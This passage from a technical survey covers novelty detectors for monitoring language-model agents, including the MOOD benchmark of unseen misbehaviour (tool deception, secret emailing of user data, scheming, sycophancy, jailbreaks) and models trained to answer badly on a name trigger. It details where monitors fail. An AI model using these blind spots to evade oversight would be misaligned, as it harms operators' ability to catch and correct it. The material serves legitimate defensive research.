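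Score-based detectors estimate the slope of the density. Confusingly, the "score" here is not the novelty score but the gradient of log p(h), an arrow s(h) that points towards denser regions. A diffusion model learns these arrows by adding noise to the reference vectors and training a network to predict the noise. Recovering the density itself from the network can take about 1,000 evaluations, which *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) considers expensive for live use. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compute a cheaper quantity in a method they call ReSCOPED:

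T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / κ(h),

where κ(h) measures how sharply log p curves around h. For a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, T is ‖h‖²/D, which is close to 1 for ordinary vectors. They then apply kernel density estimation to the reference set's values of T, so a step can stand out because its T is too low as well as too high.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) fits several of these models to the same image classifiers' activations. The AUROCs below measure how well each model distinguishes familiar images from fairly similar unfamiliar ones. The plain Gaussian ignores correlations.

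| Detector | Classifier of 10 kinds of object | Classifier of 200 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Kernel density | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion model's density | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The diffusion model took over three hours to train in the first case and about 19 hours in the second, where it did little better than guessing. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 kinds of object. Nearest-neighbour detectors need no training and did better in both cases, so an operator has little reason to start with the more elaborate models.

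### Perplexity as a density score on text

Perplexity applies the same idea to text. A language model gives each token x_t a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The operator can use an existing language model or train one on accepted text.

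Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, whereas activations can also reflect what the text means. In the grocery case, a cheerful confirmation usually follows such a request, so the false reply may well have low perplexity. More generally, an agent picks words that its own model rates as probable, whether or not the resulting statement is true. A rare surname or a long file path also raises perplexity, even though it is harmless.

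*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared perplexity with distances between activations. The perplexity came from GPT-2, an early language model, after it was trained on the familiar texts, and the activations came from RoBERTa. Some unfamiliar texts belonged to the same task as the familiar ones but came from another source, such as long film reviews in place of short ones. Others came from the same source but belonged to new categories, such as requests that an assistant did not support.

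| Detector | AUROC, new source | AUROC, new category |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbours, RoBERTa as pretrained | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours, RoBERTa trained on the task | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Mahalanobis distances came within 0.05 of the nearest-neighbour results throughout, so the model's training mattered much more than the choice of distance. Training RoBERTa on the task separated the categories but erased general features of the text, such as its length, that would have revealed a new source. Chen and colleagues recommend putting the distances from both versions of the model on the same scale and averaging them. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. A newer model might give better perplexity scores, but a fluent false statement would still be easy to predict.

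### Why low density is a poor definition of novelty

Density-based detectors treat improbable vectors as novel. They can fail even if the fitted density is exactly right. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a simple example in which the familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a tiny variance. The average log density under the familiar distribution is −1.42 for the familiar data and about −0.92 for the foreign data, because the foreign data all lie near the peak.

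Something similar happens with real images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for new photographs of the same kind and 2.39 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average, and each bit saved doubles the likelihood. Other types of generative model showed the same pattern. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they fall inside the region the photographs cover.

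In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be one that real data never come near. A Gaussian is densest at its mean, but in 3,600 dimensions its samples typically lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 60 from it. An activation vector exactly at the mean would therefore be very unusual, yet detectors based on density or Mahalanobis distance would score it as perfectly normal. A typicality test partly fixes this by flagging any vector whose log density is far from the usual value in either direction. This would help detect vectors that are suspiciously close to the mean, but not vectors from a different distribution that lie at the usual distance.

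A deeper objection is that density depends on the coordinates. Suppose an activation x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.9 is nine times as probable as 0.1. If the next layer passes on x² instead, the density becomes 1 everywhere. If it passes on x⁴, the density is 0.6 at the point that was 0.9 and 50 at the point that was 0.1, so the ranking is reversed. No information has been lost, because anyone could recover x. The general rule is

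p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

which means that density falls wherever a transformation spreads points apart. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that one can nearly always find a reversible transformation that makes the density uniform, and others that give each point almost any density one likes. They argue that whether an event is anomalous shouldn't depend on how someone chose to write it down.

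Nearest-neighbour distances depend on the coordinates too. If one activation were 100 times larger than the others, it would dominate every distance. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for differences in scale, but not for nonlinear transformations like x⁴.

This objection means that density isn't guaranteed to work, but it can still work in a well-chosen space. Training tends to move apart inputs that call for different outputs, so a trained network's coordinates are not arbitrary. Järve and colleagues prove that density gives the best possible AUROC if the unfamiliar data are spread evenly over the space. An operator who relies on density is therefore assuming that an agent's failures are spread evenly over its activation space, which seems unlikely when many failures differ from ordinary steps in only one detail.

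### Comparing with a background distribution

If the operator knew how the bad steps were distributed, the best novelty score would be the likelihood ratio

p_bad(h) / p_reference(h).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score has higher recall at any given FPR than the ratio of p_bad to the reference density. Using the reference density alone treats p_bad as constant. Since p_bad is unknown for unforeseen failures, a detector based on the ratio must substitute a background distribution for it.

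Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second, "background" model on a corrupted copy of their training data. They replaced randomly chosen pixels or letters, typically 10–20% of them, which destroyed the meaningful patterns but kept general properties, such as how much of an image is empty. The score is the difference in log likelihood between the two models, so properties that both capture equally well cancel out. The AUROC for telling photographs from images of house numbers rose from 0.095, far worse than guessing, to 0.93. For telling DNA of known bacteria from DNA of unknown bacteria, it rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

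This repair is less dependable than it appears from those figures. A table of earlier results in Barkley and colleagues' paper lists the likelihood ratio at 0.06 for the same photographs and house numbers, so success seems to depend heavily on how the two models are built. Ren and colleagues also used other unfamiliar data to choose how much corruption to apply, although they found that simulated examples could work instead.

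The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea with two Gaussians. For an agent, the background could be activations from general text or from other agents' work. Either choice is a guess about what failures resemble, which weakens the claim that novelty detection needs no such guess. If a failure's activations are no closer to the background than to the reference set, the ratio won't detect it.

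### Local and global methods on frozen models

Recent results suggest that the choice of detector matters less when the underlying model is better. Barkley and colleagues compared a single Gaussian, which describes the overall shape of the reference set, with ReSCOPED, which describes the density close to each vector. They tested both detectors without category labels on 59 combinations of model and task. The models were frozen, meaning they were not trained further for the task.

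In one language task, the detectors had to recognise requests outside 150 known categories. In the other, they had to tell film reviews from other kinds of text. In both tasks, the detectors used activations averaged over all the tokens.

| Model | Requests: Mahalanobis | Requests: ReSCOPED | Reviews: Mahalanobis | Reviews: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
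| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The better detector depended on the task with BERT, but the two were practically equal with the largest Qwen3 model. On images, the average gap between them on a hard task similarly shrank from 0.09 for the smallest model in one family to 0.005 for the largest.

For an operator with a capable model, these results favour starting with the Mahalanobis distance, which is simpler and needs less computation. ReSCOPED's extra computation is modest, though, at 5.4 milliseconds per check for the largest Qwen3 model. The comparison didn't include nearest neighbours or LOF, and detectors with equal AUROCs may still miss different cases. The comparison also tested unfamiliar topics and sources, not an agent's mistakes. Even the AUROC of 0.90 on requests is below the 0.98 that Podolskiy and colleagues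 achieved on a similar task with a much smaller model, which they had trained on the known categories.

| Detector | Main assumption | Data needed | Cost per step | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Normal activations form one Gaussian cloud | Thousands of vectors, or fewer with shrinkage | One matrix product | Gaps between clusters |
| Nearest neighbours | Failures lie far from accepted steps | More than k examples of each legitimate task | Search of all stored vectors | Failures close to accepted steps |
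| Local outlier factor | Failures are more isolated than their neighbours | As for nearest neighbours | Search, plus neighbours' densities | Failures near sparse groups |
| Gaussian mixture | Normal activations form a known number of Gaussian clusters | Enough per cluster to estimate a covariance | One matrix product per cluster | Failures inside a broad cluster |
| Kernel density | One width suits the whole reference set | Impractically many vectors in high dimensions | Comparison with all stored vectors | Most failures in high dimensions |
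| Normalizing flow | Failures have low density | Large reference set and a training run | One pass through a network | Foreign data in dense regions |
| Autoencoder | Failures are harder to rebuild | Large reference set and a training run | One pass through a network | Failures made of familiar patterns |
| Deep SVDD | Failures land far from the learned centre | Large reference set and a training run | One pass through a network | Differences the network has discarded |
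| ReSCOPED | Failures change the density's local slope or curvature | Reference set and a short training run | One pass, plus a derivative | Failures with an ordinary value of T |
| Perplexity | Failures have improbable wording | A language model, ideally trained on accepted text | Little if the agent's token probabilities are available | Fluent false statements |
| Likelihood ratio | Failures resemble the background more than the reference set | A second dataset or a corrupted copy of the first | Two density calculations | Failures unlike the chosen background |

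## What these detectors catch in tests on language models

Most of the results so far concern whether a detector can tell one kind of text or image from another, but an operator needs to know whether it flags a misbehaving language model. Feng and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations, and Johnston and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to answer badly on cue. In both studies, novelty scores helped detect some kinds of misbehaviour but hardly helped with others.

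### Screening requests

An early use of these detectors on chatbots was to screen what users asked for. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this at Anthropic as a way to reject strange or harmful requests. They fitted a Gaussian to a model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then scored new requests with a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance:

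score = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (h − μ).

Σ_diag keeps the variances from Σ and sets the correlations to zero, so the score is high when the numbers in a vector occur in an unusual combination. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. They usually rise together, so (1.5, −1.5) is a more unusual combination than (1.5, 1.5). The first term is 45 for (1.5, −1.5) and 2.4 for (1.5, 1.5), and the second term is 4.5 for both. The scores are therefore about 40 and −2.

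The detector distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 when it used activations from a layer about halfway through a 52-billion-parameter model. It did worse on smaller models. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful requests raised the AUROC to 0.94. With those ten examples, it reached 0.86 even on a model 4,000 times smaller. An operator who already has a few examples of harmful requests should use them.

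Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, apply novelty detection to agents with a narrow job, which should reject requests outside it or pass them to another agent. Their method relies on sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The non-zero entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as business acquisitions or software updates. The method has four steps:

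1. Run the model on in-scope text and list the ten strongest features at each layer, leaving out those that are common in all kinds of text.
2. Count how often each feature at one layer occurs together with each feature at the next, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. List the features of a new request in the same way and look up the probability p of each pair.
4. Average −log p over all the pairs and layers, and reject or reroute the request if the result is too high.

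When the in-scope text came from online newsgroups, the AUROC was above 0.9 for detecting text from each of four unrelated collections. For detecting requests outside 150 known categories, it was 0.74, and catching 95% of those requests would have required rejecting 83% of the legitimate ones. A larger model raised the AUROC to 0.84 and cut the rejection rate to 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many specific tasks. Some errors also occur because in-scope and out-of-scope topics overlap. When business news was in scope, the technology articles that the detector accepted most confidently were mostly about company earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits.

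The features can show a reviewer why a request raised an alarm, which a distance measurement alone can't do. But these tests used labelled text rather than a working agent, and a scope check also runs before the agent has done anything. In the grocery case, the request would pass because adding an item to a to-do list is what the agent is for.

### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a monitor on unforeseen failures requires failures it has never learned to recognise. Existing guard models are unsuitable because they were trained on large collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven types of misbehaviour that the set did not include. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

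The narrow set contains about 85,000 conversations, with user messages taken from a public collection of chatbot requests. One language model wrote the replies, with instructions on how harmful to be, and another rated how harmful they were. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training conversations for each type of misbehaviour. It flagged less than 1% of the sampled conversations for four of the types and up to 7.8% for the others. They attribute most of these matches to the searching model's mistakes.

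They combined each guard's score with a novelty score:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice needed no examples of the new failures. They then set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceeded it. This false-alarm rate is per conversation, and false alarms would accumulate over the many steps of an agent's task.

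The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Type | Example | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Harmful answer of a kind in the training set | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | Answer to a harmful request written in cipher | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | Report of success after a tool returns an error | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
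| Tool deception, hidden calls | Secret email of the user's data during a maths question | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Database command open to tampering | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Private plan to endanger the user behind friendly advice | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Lavish praise for skipping a safety check | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly harmful advice that steers the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

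Feng and colleagues report average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone, 44.8% when the Mahalanobis distance is added, and 45.7% when perplexity is added too. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the top row. For the seven unfamiliar types alone, the averages are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, so the two novelty detectors together raise recall by about 8 percentage points.

About 60% of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance came from jailbreaks and scheming. Tool deception and insecure code are the failures most like those of office and coding agents, and no monitor in the table caught more than 9% of either. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance raised the overall average but reduced the catches of these failures by at least two-thirds. An operator of a tool-using agent would have done better without perplexity.

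Feng and colleagues also trained five guards separately, but their scores were so similar that taking the highest was slightly worse than using one guard. Another monitor was a language model prompted to rate each conversation's alignment from 0 to 100. With Gemma 2 9B, it caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any monitor in the table. However, it gave some ordinary safe conversations low ratings, which forced a strict threshold, and its average recall was only 18.2%. With the other five models they tried, it caught nothing.

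Training on related failures was far more effective than novelty detection. Feng and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter guard on six types of failure and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each type in turn. Without any novelty detection, its average recall was 52%. It caught 31% of the false reports about tools when that type was left out. Most of that came from training on hidden tool calls, since adding only those to the training data gave 28%. Labelled examples of one kind of tool deception therefore helped about ten times as much as the Mahalanobis distance in catching the other kind. Feng and colleagues did not add novelty detectors to the more broadly trained guards, so we don't know how much of the 8-point gain would remain with those guards. Companies have trained their own guard models on even more types of failure.

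MOOD also has no conversations in which a tool fails and the assistant honestly says so. Without them, it's unclear whether the lie or just the error message triggers an alarm. Likewise, a request in cipher might look unfamiliar even if the assistant refused it.

The monitors scored finished conversations using a guard model's activations. The benchmark did not test live agents or nearest-neighbour detectors. It reports results for novelty detectors only in combination with a guard, so it measures what they add to the guard but not what they would catch alone.

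### Where the gains came from

Nearly all the benefit of the Mahalanobis distance depended on using the trained guard's activations at the last token, which gave the 44.8% figure. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, and using the last token of the original pretrained model gave 39.4%, both barely above the 38.8% for the guard with no novelty detector. Feng and colleagues made this comparison on the unfamiliar failures themselves, which an operator preparing for unforeseen failures can't do.

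Larger models mostly helped. The table gives average recall, including the familiar unsafe conversations, for monitors built on the Qwen2.5 family of open models.

| Parameters | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

The smallest model with both novelty detectors slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size. This is the study's best argument for novelty detection, because computing a distance takes much less compute than running a bigger guard. However, recall fell between the Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, from 44.8% to 43.0% with the Mahalanobis distance and from 45.7% to 40.8% with both detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. Using a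 larger model also did little to catch the hardest failures. Even with the Mahalanobis distance, the largest Qwen monitor caught 3.6% of false reports about tools, 3.2% of insecure code and 0.4% of hidden tool calls.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard increased recall most relative to the guard alone, but least in percentage points, for failures far from the line between safe and unsafe familiar conversations. On the largest Qwen model, it raised recall by only 3 points for insecure code and 3 for false reports about tools, compared with 22 for jailbreaks and 19 for scheming.

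Perplexity has a different weakness, which is that averaging over all the tokens in a conversation dilutes the signal when only a few are surprising. This happens in one test conversation, where a user asks the assistant to order a pizza and it calls a mortgage calculator instead. Perplexity worked better on sycophancy, because flattery runs through an entire reply.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

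Feng and colleagues also measured false alarms on conversations that were unfamiliar but harmless. They machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and tested the monitors built on Gemma 2 9B on them. The guard alone flagged none of the conversations, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. An operator using the Mahalanobis distance would have had to review nearly everything its few Swahili-speaking customers wrote.

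They then added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set. The share flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking them.

A few extreme examples can change a Gaussian this much because they greatly increase the variance in the direction where they lie. Suppose n reference vectors barely vary in one direction, and every Swahili conversation lies at the same distant point along it. If k of these conversations join the reference set, the squared distance of any other Swahili conversation along that direction is at most n/k, however far away that point is. With 40,000 reference vectors and 20 additions, the limit is 2,000. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 2,000 may not stand out.

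The larger variance also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the detector. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the repaired detector would miss them. The repair was also an easy case because the 20 examples and the test conversations were translated in the same way. Real users might mix languages or write in dialect, and an agent will also encounter new file formats and software. Someone would have to notice and approve examples of each. Even after the repair, the false positive rate on Swahili was more than seven times the 1% rate on familiar conversations.

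### Models that answer badly on cue

Johnston and colleagues read the activations of the model that gave the answers, which is closer to monitoring an agent through its own activations. They trained two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on yes-or-no questions about subjects such as arithmetic and city populations. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from one list, which included Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when the name came from another list, which included Bob. The researchers call such models "quirky".

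The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test contained hard questions with new names, some Alice-like and some Bob-like, and the detector had to pick out the questions with Bob-like names. This imitates a real difficulty, since an agent will often do harder work than its developers have checked.

EleutherAI, which ran the study, had earlier used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could succeed on that version just by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. With 16 names of each type, the Mahalanobis distance did worse or no better on every task but one. Real triggers for bad behaviour are likely to be subtler than these names.

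The table compares detectors on Llama's activations, with scores combined across layers. The arithmetic column shows the average AUROC for five tasks. For sentiment, the model had to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

| Detector | Arithmetic | City populations | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sparse features never active in the reference set | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
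| Mahalanobis distance after a normalizing flow | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Density from the flow | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Four of the detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none was much better than guessing on the other two subjects. The model had learned to answer differently for Bob-like names in all three, so there was a difference to detect. Results for Llama were also near 0.5 on three other tasks, but it had not properly learned the bad behaviour on those. The flow's density did worst on average, though the flow was trained on the original model's activations rather than the reference set.

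The results also depended on the model. For city populations, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.99 on Mistral and 0.58 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Detection was usually easier where a model's behaviour changed more between the two types of name, with exceptions such as sentiment. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging", because a model could develop important bad behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

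Llama, the more capable of the two models, was harder to monitor, whereas Bai and colleagues found detection easier with larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues also tried the 2022 score in preliminary experiments but dropped it because the plain Mahalanobis distance worked better.

Running several of these detectors together would probably add little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse-feature count. Attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, provided more independent information. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on Mistral's activations and 0.96 on its attributions. But attribution was no better overall, and simply combining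 it with activations did not help.

Detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabelled test questions. The best such method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.74. An operator could do something similar by looking for unusual groups in an agent's recent work. This might reveal a repeated failure, but too late to prevent its first occurrence.

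Harder questions can also look novel. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, prompts with Bob-like names stood apart from those with Alice-like names along the main direction of variation. Along the second direction, hard questions with Alice-like names stood apart from the easy ones in the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance combines these differences, so it can give a correct answer a high score just because the question was hard.

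The detectors also did not single out wrong answers. The rule of thumb often gives the same answer as correct reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance recognised Bob-like prompts about equally well when the two answers agreed (AUROC 0.83) and when the rule of thumb gave a wrong answer (0.79). It was detecting the change in the prompt or in the model's method.

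## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

The monitor interrupts an agent only when the novelty score exceeds a threshold. An operator can set the threshold from the scores of ordinary work, without any examples of failure, but this controls false alarms only on future work of the same kind.

The operator scores accepted cases that are not in the reference set and sets the threshold at the score that the target share of them exceeds. With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, so it depends on very few cases.

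### False alarms per step and per task

A "case" here could be a single step or a whole task. If each of n steps has a false-alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rate at 1% per step | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
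| Task rate at 5% per step | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

To interrupt only 1% of harmless 20-step tasks, an operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per step, or one step in 2,000.

An agent's steps are not really independent. Gao gives bounds that hold however the steps are related: the task rate is at least p and at most np (or 1, if np is larger). It equals p if the steps in a task always raise alarms together, as might happen when a user's strange file stays in the prompt, and np if no task has more than one alarm. At 5% per step, a ten-step task could have a rate anywhere from 5% to 50%, and measuring more individual steps would not narrow that range.

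The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks, which means recording the highest score in each accepted task and setting the threshold so that the intended share of these maxima exceeds it. *ConfGuard* (2026) compared the two approaches in a monitor for language-model agents that work on predictive maintenance of machines. Thresholds set on separate time windows missed the false-alarm target, while those set on whole trajectories met it on both datasets.

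### Combining the scores from a run

Raising an alarm at the first step above the threshold is the same as judging a task by its highest-scoring step. This suits failures that happen in a single step, such as deleting a storage volume, but it can miss a task in which many steps are slightly unusual.

A running average is better than a single-step threshold at detecting a series of moderately unusual steps. Suppose ordinary steps have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold for a single step is 3. The average of ten ordinary steps then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Ten consecutive steps that score 1.5 would all pass the single-step threshold, although their average is almost five of these smaller standard deviations above the mean. One step scoring 5 among nine that score 0 would exceed the single-step threshold, but the average would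 be 0.5, only 1.6 of the smaller standard deviations above the mean, so the running average would probably miss it.

A cumulative sum does not require the operator to choose how many steps to average. It adds up the amount by which each score s exceeds an allowance k, and never falls below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + s_t − k).

With an allowance of 0.5, each step that scores 1.5 adds 1 to the sum, while an ordinary step subtracts 0.5 on average. A threshold of 4.5 would raise an alarm after five such high-scoring steps. As with the maximum, the operator should set the threshold using the highest value the sum reaches in each accepted task.

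*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accumulates alarms instead of raw scores. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by about 6 for each request that exceeds a threshold set for 5% false alarms, and by about 0.74 for each request that doesn't. It signals a change when the total reaches 100, which takes three alarms in a row from the starting total. If the true alarm rate never exceeds the calibrated one, the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. *SCOPE* applies this test to a stream of separate requests. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a related test within an agent's run to limit the chance of flagging a successful run, regardless of its length.

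*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-valuators with a single fixed threshold on solutions to math problems, using scores from a separate model that checks each step. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but raised their alarms much later than the fixed threshold, which typically raised them about halfway through the solution. A late alarm may be useless for an agent that can take irreversible actions, so applying a fixed threshold to the maximum score seems the better default.

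### How many normal tasks are enough

A threshold based on a few tasks may let through far more false alarms than intended. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m independent normal tasks as the threshold. If more than a share α of all normal tasks would exceed some value, the chance that m tasks all stay below it is less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is no more than α, the operator needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, which gives

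m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, certifying a false-alarm rate of 10% takes at least 29 normal tasks. Certifying 5% takes at least 59, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. Gao credits Tong, Feng and Li (2016), *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, with earlier work on such minimum sample sizes. *E-valuator* applies the same rule and treats the calibration set as too small when (1 − α)ⁿ is greater than δ.

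With the minimum number of calibration tasks, only a task that scores higher than all of them raises an alarm, so recall may be very low. More calibration tasks allow a lower threshold. In Gao's tests, the threshold that certified a 5% false-alarm rate was the second-highest score with 100 normal cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. Taking the top 5% of scores would have put the thresholds at about the fifth-highest and eighteenth-highest, so requiring 95% confidence makes the monitor noticeably less sensitive.

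The tasks also have to be independent, so fifty attempts at the same request do not count as fifty tasks.

### Conformal calibration and its assumption

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold without assuming that scores follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. For a new case x, and n normal calibration cases with scores sᵢ, they compute

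p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p(x) is at most α. With 999 normal cases, a new case that scores below exactly nine of them gets p = 10/1,000 = 1%, just low enough for an alarm at a 1% target. If the new case is also normal and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of an alarm is at most 1%.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, so a particular set can still give too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish it from the stronger guarantee in the previous section, which holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets and requires more data or a stricter threshold. When Bista and colleagues calibrated one of their email classifiers for a 1% false alarm rate, the actual rate averaged 0.6% whether they used 100 or 1,000 emails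 for calibration, but the standard deviation between calibration sets was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with future normal cases would make no statistical difference. This is reasonable for data from a single source. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) tested a conformal detector on two specialised language models, each on held-out data from its own domain. The false-alarm rate stayed within the bound at every setting for one model and at most settings for the other.

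The guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only if future normal work resembles past work, but operators install novelty detectors because future work may be different. Bista and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between calibration cases and future normal cases is ε, a detector with a target rate of α can have a false-alarm rate as high as α + ε. For example, if 5% of an agent's future harmless tasks are of a kind that never appeared in calibration, a 1% target guarantees only that the rate will be at most about 6%. In one of their tests, moving from one collection of legitimate email to another raised the rate from within the 1% target to 2.1%.

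Li and colleagues found much larger effects with detectors on language models' activations. They calibrated several detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on questions from bank customers, then had another model reword 500 such questions without changing what the customers wanted. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all the reworded questions, nearest neighbours flagged 73%, and a supervised probe trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar requests flagged 13%. In a separate test with movie reviews, all the detectors' false-alarm rates stayed close to 5% on new examples from the same source as their calibration data.

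Their results also include an extreme case where a detector had a good AUROC but a useless threshold. The Mahalanobis distance separated newsgroup posts from sentences in an unrelated language task with an AUROC of 0.84. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the unrelated sentences, because about one in 20 newsgroup posts scored higher than all of them.

The false-alarm rate that conformal thresholds are meant to guarantee can be unreliable on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Conformal thresholds based on each episode's maximum score met their false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones.

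Podolinsky and colleagues' method looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and a recall target with 90% confidence, and returns no threshold if none qualifies. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, the thresholds always met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks, and met it on new tasks in 40–86% of runs. But the method requires recorded failures, which an operator preparing for unforeseen failures doesn't have.

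### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao examined how well probes with a good AUROC perform at a threshold an operator could use. Gao audited supervised probes in four settings, certifying the thresholds at 95% confidence on separate normal cases. Two settings involved single messages. In one, the probe identified high-stakes requests, and in the other, it predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse to answer.

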